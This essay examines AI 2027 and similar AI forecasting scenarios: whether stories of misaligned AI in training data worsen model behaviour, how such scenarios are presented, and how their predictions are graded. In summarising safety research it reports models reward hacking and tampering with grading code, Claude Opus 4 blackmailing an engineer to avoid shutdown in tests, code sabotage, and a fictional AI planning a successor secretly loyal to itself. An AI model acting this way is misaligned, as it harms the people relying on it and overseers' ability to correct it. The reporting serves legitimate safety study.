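During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. If much of what people have written about AI describes it lying and seizing power, the model may learn to predict that an AI behaves this way, and then do the same when told that it is an AI. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, set out this hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) and asked for experiments. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" (*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*).

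Anthropic ran one relevant experiment in January 2025. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents about a fictional Claude that often cheats to score highly in training. The documents contained no examples of the cheating itself. One small model cheated on 4.1% of test tasks before training on these documents and 7.2% afterwards. Documents about a Claude that never cheats lowered the rate to 2.9%. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's work, but some smaller effects remained. The researchers used up to 150 million tokens of such text (a token is a word or part of one), which they listed as a key limitation.

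Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI from one model's training text. For other models, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs behave badly, or in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

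The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. They had Claude write the dilemmas from well-known texts on AI safety, including AI 2027. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI has to design its successor, and it plans to make the successor loyal to itself. In the dilemma based on this passage, the model has to choose between a successor that serves its developers and one that secretly serves the model's own goals.

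The table shows how often the models chose the bad answer when told they were AIs, before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 41% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AIs added only at the very end | 74% | 48% |
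| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good AIs added only at the very end | 1% | 14% |

So text about AI does affect behaviour, and in this experiment further training didn't remove the effect. The harm from bad examples is much less consistent than the benefit from good ones. Adding bad examples throughout raised the rate by only six points, and not at all on questions from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of the artificial documents. After further training, this model did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early may represent it more clearly, so later training can target it. But adding about a tenth as much text right at the end had a larger and more lasting effect.

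A scenario on the web mostly gets mixed in with other pretraining text, as in the third row. But developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining, and that text could include a polished, widely discussed scenario.

The experiment has other limits. The models only had to choose an answer, which is easier than carrying out a plot, and they weren't capable enough for more realistic tests. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind. Their further training was simpler than a leading company's and did little to address the risks in the questions. Removing text about AI took out neutral discussion along with the warnings, so the 14-point gap between the first two rows isn't the effect of warnings alone.

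Anthropic has found signs of the same problem in a much more capable model. In 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs of a test where the model was about to be shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the safety training hadn't covered situations where the model acts on its own. They think that in those situations the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected a fictional AI to behave, probably because of science fiction in its pretraining. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

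They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate test, models that started out better behaved remained so throughout later training. Stories had worked poorly for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because their models were too small to apply a story's lesson to a new situation. Anthropic also made other changes to its training, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

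### Whether this is a reason to keep quiet

Kokotajlo takes this worry less seriously than the one about races. He told Sun that if an AI would take over because it had read AI 2027, its makers have built it the wrong way and something else would probably go wrong anyway. He compared such an AI to a rocket with raccoons in the machinery. The crew should take the raccoons out, but even then they shouldn't get on the rocket.

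There is good evidence that deleting frightening stories about AI from training data wouldn't make these systems trustworthy. Anthropic fixed the blackmail, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model given standard safety training behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working on its own.

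But the reply doesn't answer Sun's question. A company can deploy an AI system that nobody should trust, and OpenBrain does roughly that in AI 2027. If Kokotajlo expects companies to use systems they don't understand, he should care whether his writing makes those systems slightly worse, even though the companies would deserve most of the blame.

The better defence is that one scenario adds very little to the training data. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls one more scenario "a drop in the ocean", since AIs learn from almost everything people have ever written. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens to the first stage of pretraining, so a scenario of 50,000 tokens would need 100,000 copies to match that amount. Articles, videos and arguments about AI 2027 multiply its presence in the data, but probably not by that much. The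 whole body of writing about dangerous AI may matter, but it would change very little if one author chose not to publish.

Developers can also solve the problem much more easily than authors can. The team recommends cleaning the training data if the effect turns out to be serious. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI. Many of their good examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Somebody had to think of the harmful options first, so warnings are useful for writing such examples.

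In the comments on TurnTrout's post, Kokotajlo asked for a notice saying that people should intervene on the AIs, not on what people say to each other. TurnTrout refused at first. He said that whether people should have written the warnings is an empirical question, and that public discussion has a downside if the effect is strong and developers ignore it. He later added a notice saying that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions and that self-censorship wouldn't make a noticeable difference.

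The case for withholding particular details is stronger. Tice and colleagues point out that a model could use detailed descriptions of how people monitor AI reasoning to work out when someone is watching. This harm comes from accurate information, so good examples won't offset it. A website can ask AI companies not to collect such a text, though not all will comply. An author can also leave the most sensitive details out of a scenario without changing its plot.

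### What a forecaster can do

One option is to publish a conditional forecast. Lifland and colleagues base theirs on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments read it and impose a pause, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition wasn't met. Readers can also see that the outcome depends on a decision. But many people read only the post's headline, which omits the condition and says that it looks like the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

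Publishing the chance of a slowdown as well would help. Suppose an explosion by some date is 60% likely without a slowdown and impossible with one. If a slowdown is 20% likely, the overall chance of an explosion is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. A reader who sees all three numbers is less likely to treat the 60% as fixed, and a reader who wants to prevent the explosion can see that making a slowdown more likely would lower the overall chance.

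Explicit branches do the same in a story, if they come early enough. To counter the race argument, an author could write a branch in which a government reads the forecast, speeds up and provokes its rival. Officials tempted to use the scenario as a reason to race would then read about their own reaction and its likely results. They might still ignore that branch, but they couldn't easily claim that the author supported them.

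A forecaster still can't tell whether publishing does more good than harm. In the example above, suppose that publication raises the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 30%, which lowers the chance of an explosion from 48% to 42%. That would be a large effect for one website, but nobody could observe it, because the explosion will either happen or not, and both outcomes are quite likely with or without the forecast. The effects on different readers may also cancel out, if the same text persuades a senator to support a treaty and an investor to fund another AI company. And the effects can take decades to appear, as they did with Yudkowsky's early warnings. Researchers can test how stories about dangerous AI affect a model by training it with and without them, but they can't observe how 2025 would have gone if AI 2027 hadn't been published.

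## Can one text serve several aims?

Authors give several purposes for AI scenarios, and these call for different kinds of writing. An author trying to work out their own views does best with rough drafts that they can throw away. Critics need dates and numbers that could turn out wrong. People who don't follow AI are more likely to finish one exciting story than a set of five. Officials have to prepare for several futures and have little time, so they want a short summary of each.

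The aims also differ in how much work they take. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he probably spent two months working half-time on his 2021 essay, or about one month full-time. By his figures, AI 2027 took at least thirty times as much work. With that effort, the five-person team could have written a new forecast like the 2021 essay about once a week for half a year. They might have learned more that way, but far fewer people would have read the results. Rough drafts are also much easier to correct when their author's predicted dates change.

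### The year in the title

When the team began drafting in January 2024, the story's date matched Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which had been 2027 since late 2022. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was later, at 2038 when drafting began and 2031 at publication. The story followed Kokotajlo's view because the team preferred to give one person the final say instead of averaging everyone's opinions. A co-author later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date in between.

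The authors could still honestly call 2027 the most likely year. The invented numbers below show how this is possible for a forecaster somewhere between Kokotajlo and Lifland.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 11% | 53% |
| 2030 | 8% | 61% |
| 2031–2035 | 19% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

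The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. This forecaster gives a 72% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027 or not at all.

One defender of the choice compared it to planning a project. Someone who writes out every step may find that they take four months in total, but will tell the boss six, because something usually goes wrong. The extra two months don't belong to any particular step. Similarly, a story set in 2029 would have needed a specific delay, such as a war or a chip shortage. A story without one is easier to follow and to criticise, but its date will tend to be too early.

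This explains the date in the story, but the authors didn't have to put it in the title. They held a survey to choose a name. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", modeled on the title of his 2021 essay, then "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Others had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. Of these choices, he now thinks only the last would have been better than "AI 2027". That option still had the year in its web address, superintelligence2027.com, and one reader objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like.

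A long-time writer on AI risk complained that the team had sacrificed its credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Others thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the date more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. He is glad that many readers now think AGI could come soon, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. The team thinks it is at least as important to forecast how fast progress will be after AGI as when AGI will arrive, but readers paid far less attention to the speed. The title probably brought in readers, but it also led them to argue about a date the authors were unsure of.

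### Rewriting the story for readers

Lifland says Scott Alexander spent much less time on AI 2027 than the other authors but probably contributed a great deal to its success. Some of that contribution came from his fame. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he had gone on a podcast with Kokotajlo hoping his celebrity would make people listen, like a Hollywood actor appearing beside an expert on famine. So we can't tell from the visitor numbers how much his prose helped.

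In the same post, Alexander hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or get people to explain specifically why they disagreed. Engaging prose helps make the timeline feel plausible whether or not it is right. But to disagree specifically, a reader needs to know how sure the authors are of each claim, and the style makes this hard to tell. The narrator uses the same confident present tense for everything, from people asking an AI to order a burrito in mid-2025 to an AI plotting against its makers two years later.

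The AI Futures Project was much less sure of the later events. In a box at the end of the 2026 section, the authors explain that the forecast up to that point is better supported. During 2027, the story's AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at everything. The authors think this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, so a year's progress could take about ten weeks or five years. In another box, just before the branch, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

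These boxes are clear and honest, and critics will find them useful. But readers caught up in the plot have to leave the story to read them. If the narrator had sounded less certain as 2027 went on, readers would have noticed the change without opening a box, but the story would also have become less gripping just as it reached its most dramatic events.

### Two endings or three

Writing the second ending was partly a way for the authors to find out what they thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that it was harder to write than the first, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. Lifland says they tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find a way for international politics to allow such a long delay that seemed realistic.

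The authors may have learned more from this failure than from the ending they published, in which a short slowdown is enough. But readers see only the version that worked. Someone who presses the green button and reads that humanity survives could easily conclude that a pause of a few months would solve the problem, although the authors had found that such a pause works only if the problem is fairly easy.

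A staff member at Lightcone, which built the website, wished there had been a third ending. They believed the authors hadn't meant to lecture anyone, but thought that having only two endings came across as a rhetorical device to present readers with a choice between changing course and disaster. They thought a third ending about an unrelated concern would have encouraged readers to work out what happens next instead of picking a side. This seems right to me as a point about form, because three endings that differ in several ways are harder to sort into a warning and a reward.

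*AI 2027* says in a box near the end that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. It doesn't endorse many of the choices in either branch, but it does say that choosing the slowdown is better than choosing the race. Critics who took the buttons as advice were therefore right about that decision, but not about most of what follows it. Sympathetic readers don't always find the slowdown ending hopeful. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the race ending as human extinction and the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

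In 2025 the team planned extra branches, one of which would have illustrated its recommendations. Readers would then have had to work out which of four endings was advice. The team avoided this problem by publishing Plan A separately.

### Writing for officials

The name *Plan A* makes the text's purpose clear, and Axios introduced it as a "prescription" from the group behind the earlier predictions. The full title, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is less clear, because readers who took the year in the first title as a predicted date could easily take 2040 as a later one.

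The team also made the text more sober. It kept the auction of galaxies out of the main story, and the team members Alexander calls more dignified removed "Golden Path", his name for the plan's middle course between too fast and too slow. Alexander isn't listed as an author this time. He explains on Astral Codex Ten that he wrote somewhat less of the text, and that staying off the list lets him discuss the plan as he likes with less bad publicity. A famous co-author attracts readers, but opponents can use anything he writes against the plan, which matters more when the authors want governments to adopt it.

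Some strange material remained, such as acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by each predicting what the other will do. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought this would mean nothing to politicians. Another guessed that the scenario would raise its authors' status and so get them invited to give advice. If so, a long and famous scenario could influence officials who haven't read it, and the aims of attracting attention and advising governments would support each other.

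Britain's Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* for officials from the start. It summarises five futures before describing them in detail and doesn't estimate how likely they are. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the office chose two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The AI 2027 team instead chose its path for being likely.

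That variety is useful for testing a policy, but it gives critics little to refute. The office also says its scenarios aren't predictions, yet its first key finding, that AI capabilities will continue to increase, is one. Including it is sensible, because officials can't plan without some assumptions about the future, but it shows that a document's label may not describe everything in it.

The table compares four of these texts. The authors mostly don't say what would count as failure, so the last column is inferred from each text's aim.

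| Text | Stated aim | Form | Treatment of uncertainty | Intended reader | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What 2026 Looks Like | Clarify the author's views and get feedback | Unfinished essay with one path | Admits doubts as it goes | People who already think about AI | The author learns nothing from writing it or from the replies |
| AI 2027 | Predict accurately and start a broad debate | Dramatic story with two endings | Footnotes, boxes and supplements | The public and policymakers | The main events don't happen, or readers mistake a best guess for a certainty |
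| Plan A | Recommend a policy | One story with many supplements | Assumptions in a supplement | Policymakers, their staff and voters | The plan would turn out badly even if governments followed it |
| AI Scenarios 2030 | Help officials test policies | Five contrasting futures with a summary | Variety, without probabilities | British officials | The set omits a future that officials needed to prepare for |

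### Footnotes and headlines

AI 2027 discloses the gap between mode and median in its first footnote, which describes the team's medians as "somewhat longer" than the scenario's date but gives no years. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a team member conceded that the footnote doesn't mention Kokotajlo's median of 2028. The forecast linked in the footnote gives medians for Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, because they wrote it. Alexander was more direct with his own readers. He subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about an 80% chance that things go more slowly.

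The note that the team added to the foreword in November 2025 also mentioned the later medians, but it didn't prevent further mistakes. In January 2026, the team complained about coverage of its new forecasting model in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates any change. By that comparison, a forecaster who never changed the probabilities in the table above would seem to have moved from 2027 to 2029.

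The team admitted that it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. According to the AI Futures Project, the team wrote to the publications, but only one replied, and that one denied that anything was wrong.

A headline can mislead even when it reports the medians correctly. Lifland told AXRP that his median for an AI that fully automates coding was 2032 and his median for AGI was about 2035. His median for the time between the two was only about 15 months, not the three years a reader would naturally infer from those dates. The first milestone and the step to the second could each take much longer than expected, and these long tails make the median total time longer than the sum of the two medians.

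Journalists also attributed Lifland's results from the new model to Kokotajlo, although the website stated whose they were. The team made Kokotajlo's numbers the default, which was a better remedy than another label because a journalist who ignores the explanation will now copy the right ones. A title without a year would likewise have prevented more confusion than a clearer footnote, because people repeat a title without its footnotes.

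A commenter urged the team to rename the scenario for this reason. Kokotajlo was reluctant because renaming seemed to have major drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something the team had been saying from the beginning. He said the team was working on a second scenario, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median. The team's next large published scenario was Plan A.

Supplements work much better for critics, who have a reason to read them. In a post on further work for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project invites people to write scenarios that change any of the assumptions in its supplement. One example it gives is a version of *Plan A* that limits the chips themselves, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce. This could answer the researcher Tom Davidson, who objects to the computing power that would build up during the slowdown. Davidson and the team can argue about this in detail without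 lengthening the main story for other readers.

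## How a scenario should be scored

Critics can dispute a scenario's assumptions as soon as it is published. Once its dates have passed, anyone can compare it with what happened, though the comparison is harder than it seems.

With a probability forecast, the scoring is simple. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten of their own predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. They had given 80% to AI still being unable to play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable model beat Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, so this prediction seems to be wrong. Its Brier score is

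(0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28

If the prediction had come true, the score would have been 0.08, and lower is better. The rule also rewards honesty, because someone who thinks an event is 80% likely expects an average score of 0.32 for writing 80% and 0.40 for writing 100%.

A story gives hardly any probabilities. If a grader treats every sentence as a 100% forecast, each wrong detail gets the worst possible score, although the authors never claimed to be certain. If the grader treats the whole story as one event, the story fails, as nearly every detailed story would. The grader could guess what probabilities the authors had in mind, but would then be partly scoring that guess.

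The claims also depend on one another. A chip shortage could make a scenario's predictions about data centres, training runs and spending all wrong, and a grader who counted three errors would be counting one mistake three times. Some claims matter far more than others. A prediction that an AI will automate research is more important than one that an AI will order a burrito, though each may take up one sentence.

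### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

When Scott Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, he recalled Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right." He took this back in the next sentence and listed some errors. For example, America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI matched people at Diplomacy three years earlier than the essay predicted.

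The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The grader picked out 35 claims and marked each as right, wrong, or ambiguous and partly right.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's totals for the last two columns are each one too low.) The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year builds on the last. The grader thought the technical claims had generally been more accurate than those about society.

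This is a good record for an essay written before ChatGPT, but the grader spent only about an hour on it, or less than two minutes per claim. The grader relied mostly on intuition and changed several marks after hearing from Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

Graders can also disagree about the same sentence. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The grader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it among those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models that year. Both readings are defensible, since Kokotajlo never defined "substantially".

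The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5 and multiplied it by a correctness mark of 0, 1 or 2. This is meant to stop forecasters from collecting easy points, but it rewards wild guesses. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of being right scores 3 points on average, while a certain claim of difficulty 1 scores only 2. The grader also has to judge how surprising a claim was in 2021 while knowing how it turned out.

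Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions for the later years himself in his 2026 conversation with Collier. He was right that 2025 would bring AI agents that browse the web and work for long periods, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He also correctly predicted that safety researchers would set up situations where AIs could gain by treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. His predictions about propaganda, chip factories and video games were wrong. He sometimes expected too little. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions.

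He thinks he was lucky to get so many of the exact years right. When Collier asked how much his record should make her trust AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 has a shorter time horizon than the earlier essay, which should make it easier to get right, but it forecasts more technical transitions. The earlier essay covered a few, from models that predict text to chatbots, and then to models that reason in writing and act as agents. Those in AI 2027 include entirely new AI designs and an intelligence explosion.

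### Why readers know about this essay

People still read the 2021 essay because it did well. Suppose 50 people each write a scenario, and each has a 2% chance of matching events this closely by luck. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

That scenario becomes famous, and almost nobody looks up the other 49. The same problem affects a remark Collier half endorses, that the "crazy bullish futurists" have a better record on AI than the sensible moderates. Kokotajlo's example is Shane Legg, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, and then co-founded DeepMind. If Legg had been badly wrong, people would be less likely to mention him.

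Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because the essay got many fairly separate things right. OpenAI also hired Kokotajlo in 2022, before anyone could check most of its predictions. The best test would be to grade a group of scenarios chosen without looking at the results. The other stories from the 2021 AI Impacts workshop, where Kokotajlo wrote his, would be a good start if their authors agreed.

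AI 2027 is a fairer test in this respect because it became famous within weeks, before its predictions could be checked. Readers would have heard of it whether or not those predictions turned out to be accurate.

### How fast events are following AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures speed instead of counting hits. It assesses whether events are roughly following the AI 2027 scenario and, if so, how fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjust their expectations for the rest of the scenario to match. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long.

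SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real faults in software, shows how this works. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and the authors predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. If the predicted score rises in a straight line, the pace is

(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

So AI made about a fifth of the predicted progress on this test. The revenue forecast was much more accurate. OpenAI was bringing in about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

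Across all the numerical predictions for 2025, the authors put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which mostly kept pace, so the authors averaged within each category first. If all 15 count equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The authors had a good reason to choose the method that made them look worse, because they are less sure about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

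A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong shows why the weights matter. It quotes Alexander's retrospective on an older AI forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of company spending and computing power per dollar were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. That error and a few smaller ones made her overall forecast inaccurate. A grader who only counted her correct inputs would have missed the problem.

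The pace can also mislead when the authors change their minds about the starting point. A review on Second Thoughts reported that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of what the authors had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but that his team now thought it had started lower, and the reviewer corrected the post. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scenario has AI's contribution rise from 20% to 40%, but the authors now think it rose from 4% to 24%. The pace is 20% if the gain is measured from the original starting point (4 points out of 20), but 100% if it is measured from the corrected one.

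In July 2026 the authors added a note that the pace now looked more like 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Some of this rise may come from the update leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very low SWE-bench result. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but a grader of the whole scenario should keep them.

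The authors' biggest numerical error was about public concern. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters can explain away almost any miss if they can choose a new measure afterwards.

The authors comment passage by passage on the parts without numbers. They had put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by the end of 2025 the lead was two months at most. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together under state direction in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The authors also admit that some of their correct sentences described what was already true when they published.

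At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that AI 2027 sets in January 2027 would happen in December 2027, because January 2027 is 21 months after publication and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months. The events it sets in December 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. This assumes that the story stays the same and only its speed changes. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that getting the ordinary part right doesn't show that the leap will come. That objection seems correct to me, because the grades so far mostly test the ordinary part, which many of the scenario's critics could also have accepted.

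### Outside graders

The authors chose the predictions, the weights and the verdicts themselves. They published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its outcome, so others can redo the calculations. However, no outside group appears to have regraded the full list.

Outsiders have done smaller checks. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from the autumn of 2025, found events only about a month behind the scenario, a more favorable result than the authors' own assessment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped write, reviews a survey that AI 2027 can be compared with, in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. The respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year and the actual score was 81%, so AI 2027's authors weren't alone in being too optimistic about that test. The respondents also expected only about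 half the revenue that the leading companies took in, a much larger error than the one in AI 2027's figure for OpenAI.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's essay, is a good model for outside grading. It rates three of his main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also wrote down in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to defend a grade after the facts have changed. A panel should provide another outside judgement in April 2028, when it settles Jan Kulveit's bet against AI 2027.

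AI may eventually do much of the scoring. In early 2025, the grader of the 2021 essay tried OpenAI's o3-mini, without web access. Its correctness marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction for 2030 as if that year had passed. By August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* used two newer models for much of its scoring.

### The forecasts since publication

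Kokotajlo and Lifland kept changing their AGI forecasts after April 2025. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Part of the change came with the new model of December 2025.

They then moved their dates earlier. The table shows how their median forecast changed for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

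| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons for the April change. The length of programming task that AIs could handle was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the three had assumed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one.

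The largest change came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

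Kokotajlo's August forecast was the team's most aggressive, and it gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of AI 2027. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

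In February, AI's contribution to AI research looked like one of the scenario's worst misses. Nine months later, it was the main reason to think that events were ahead of the scenario. Nobody can observe this contribution directly, so the grade for perhaps the most important prediction in AI 2027 depends on whose estimate you accept.

METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the total were 1.3 times, with the same 80% due to AI, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24 times, which is much less unlikely under the August model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Still, a forecast that gave a 4% chance to something that then seems to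 have happened deserves a bad mark, even though the error was in the direction of AI 2027.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the team has gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the report should have surprised people less, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Someone who looked only at released models could still say that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued as before, but Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Other forecasters have moved closer to the team's view. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants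 a pause.

Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, so frequent changes aren't a fault in themselves. But the latest forecast shouldn't erase the earlier ones. A grader could keep every dated version and average the scores over time. If someone gives an event a 30% chance for a year and then 60% for a year, and it happens, the Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.32, and the average is 0.65. Lower scores are better, so the average gives the forecaster credit for improving but still counts the less accurate first year.

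### How the news of a delay aged

In January 2026, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence forecast for 2034. Gary Marcus had already declared the scenario "officially" postponed and written that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in Donald Trump's second term.

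The team's dates had started moving earlier again by April, and in November its headline was that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. The newspapers had mixed up modes and medians, and the team held the view they described for only a few months. Readers who relaxed in January because the experts had changed their minds had good reason to worry again by spring.

That doesn't make AI 2027 right, because a new forecast isn't an outcome. Marcus's prediction about Trump's term stays open until January 2029. But his claim that Kokotajlo now agreed with him about AGI this decade soon went out of date, and he would have done better to rely on his own arguments about the technology. Supporters of AI 2027 could make the same mistake by treating the team's November forecast as proof that the scenario was correct.

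### A measure for each purpose

Scenario authors say they have other aims besides accuracy, and a single grade would hide how well a scenario meets each one. The table lists a suggested measure for each aim and AI 2027's results on it.

| Purpose | Measure | AI 2027 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting events | Accuracy on a fixed list of claims, compared with other forecasters | Behind on most numbers for 2025, and possibly ahead on AI's contribution to research by late 2026 |
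| Giving critics something to answer | Errors found that change a published forecast | Corrections to the timelines model moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder by more than two years |
| Clarifying the authors' views | New ideas that outsiders judge useful and that hold up later | A few examples, all reported by the authors |
| Influencing policy | Decisions that someone can trace to the text | None in public |

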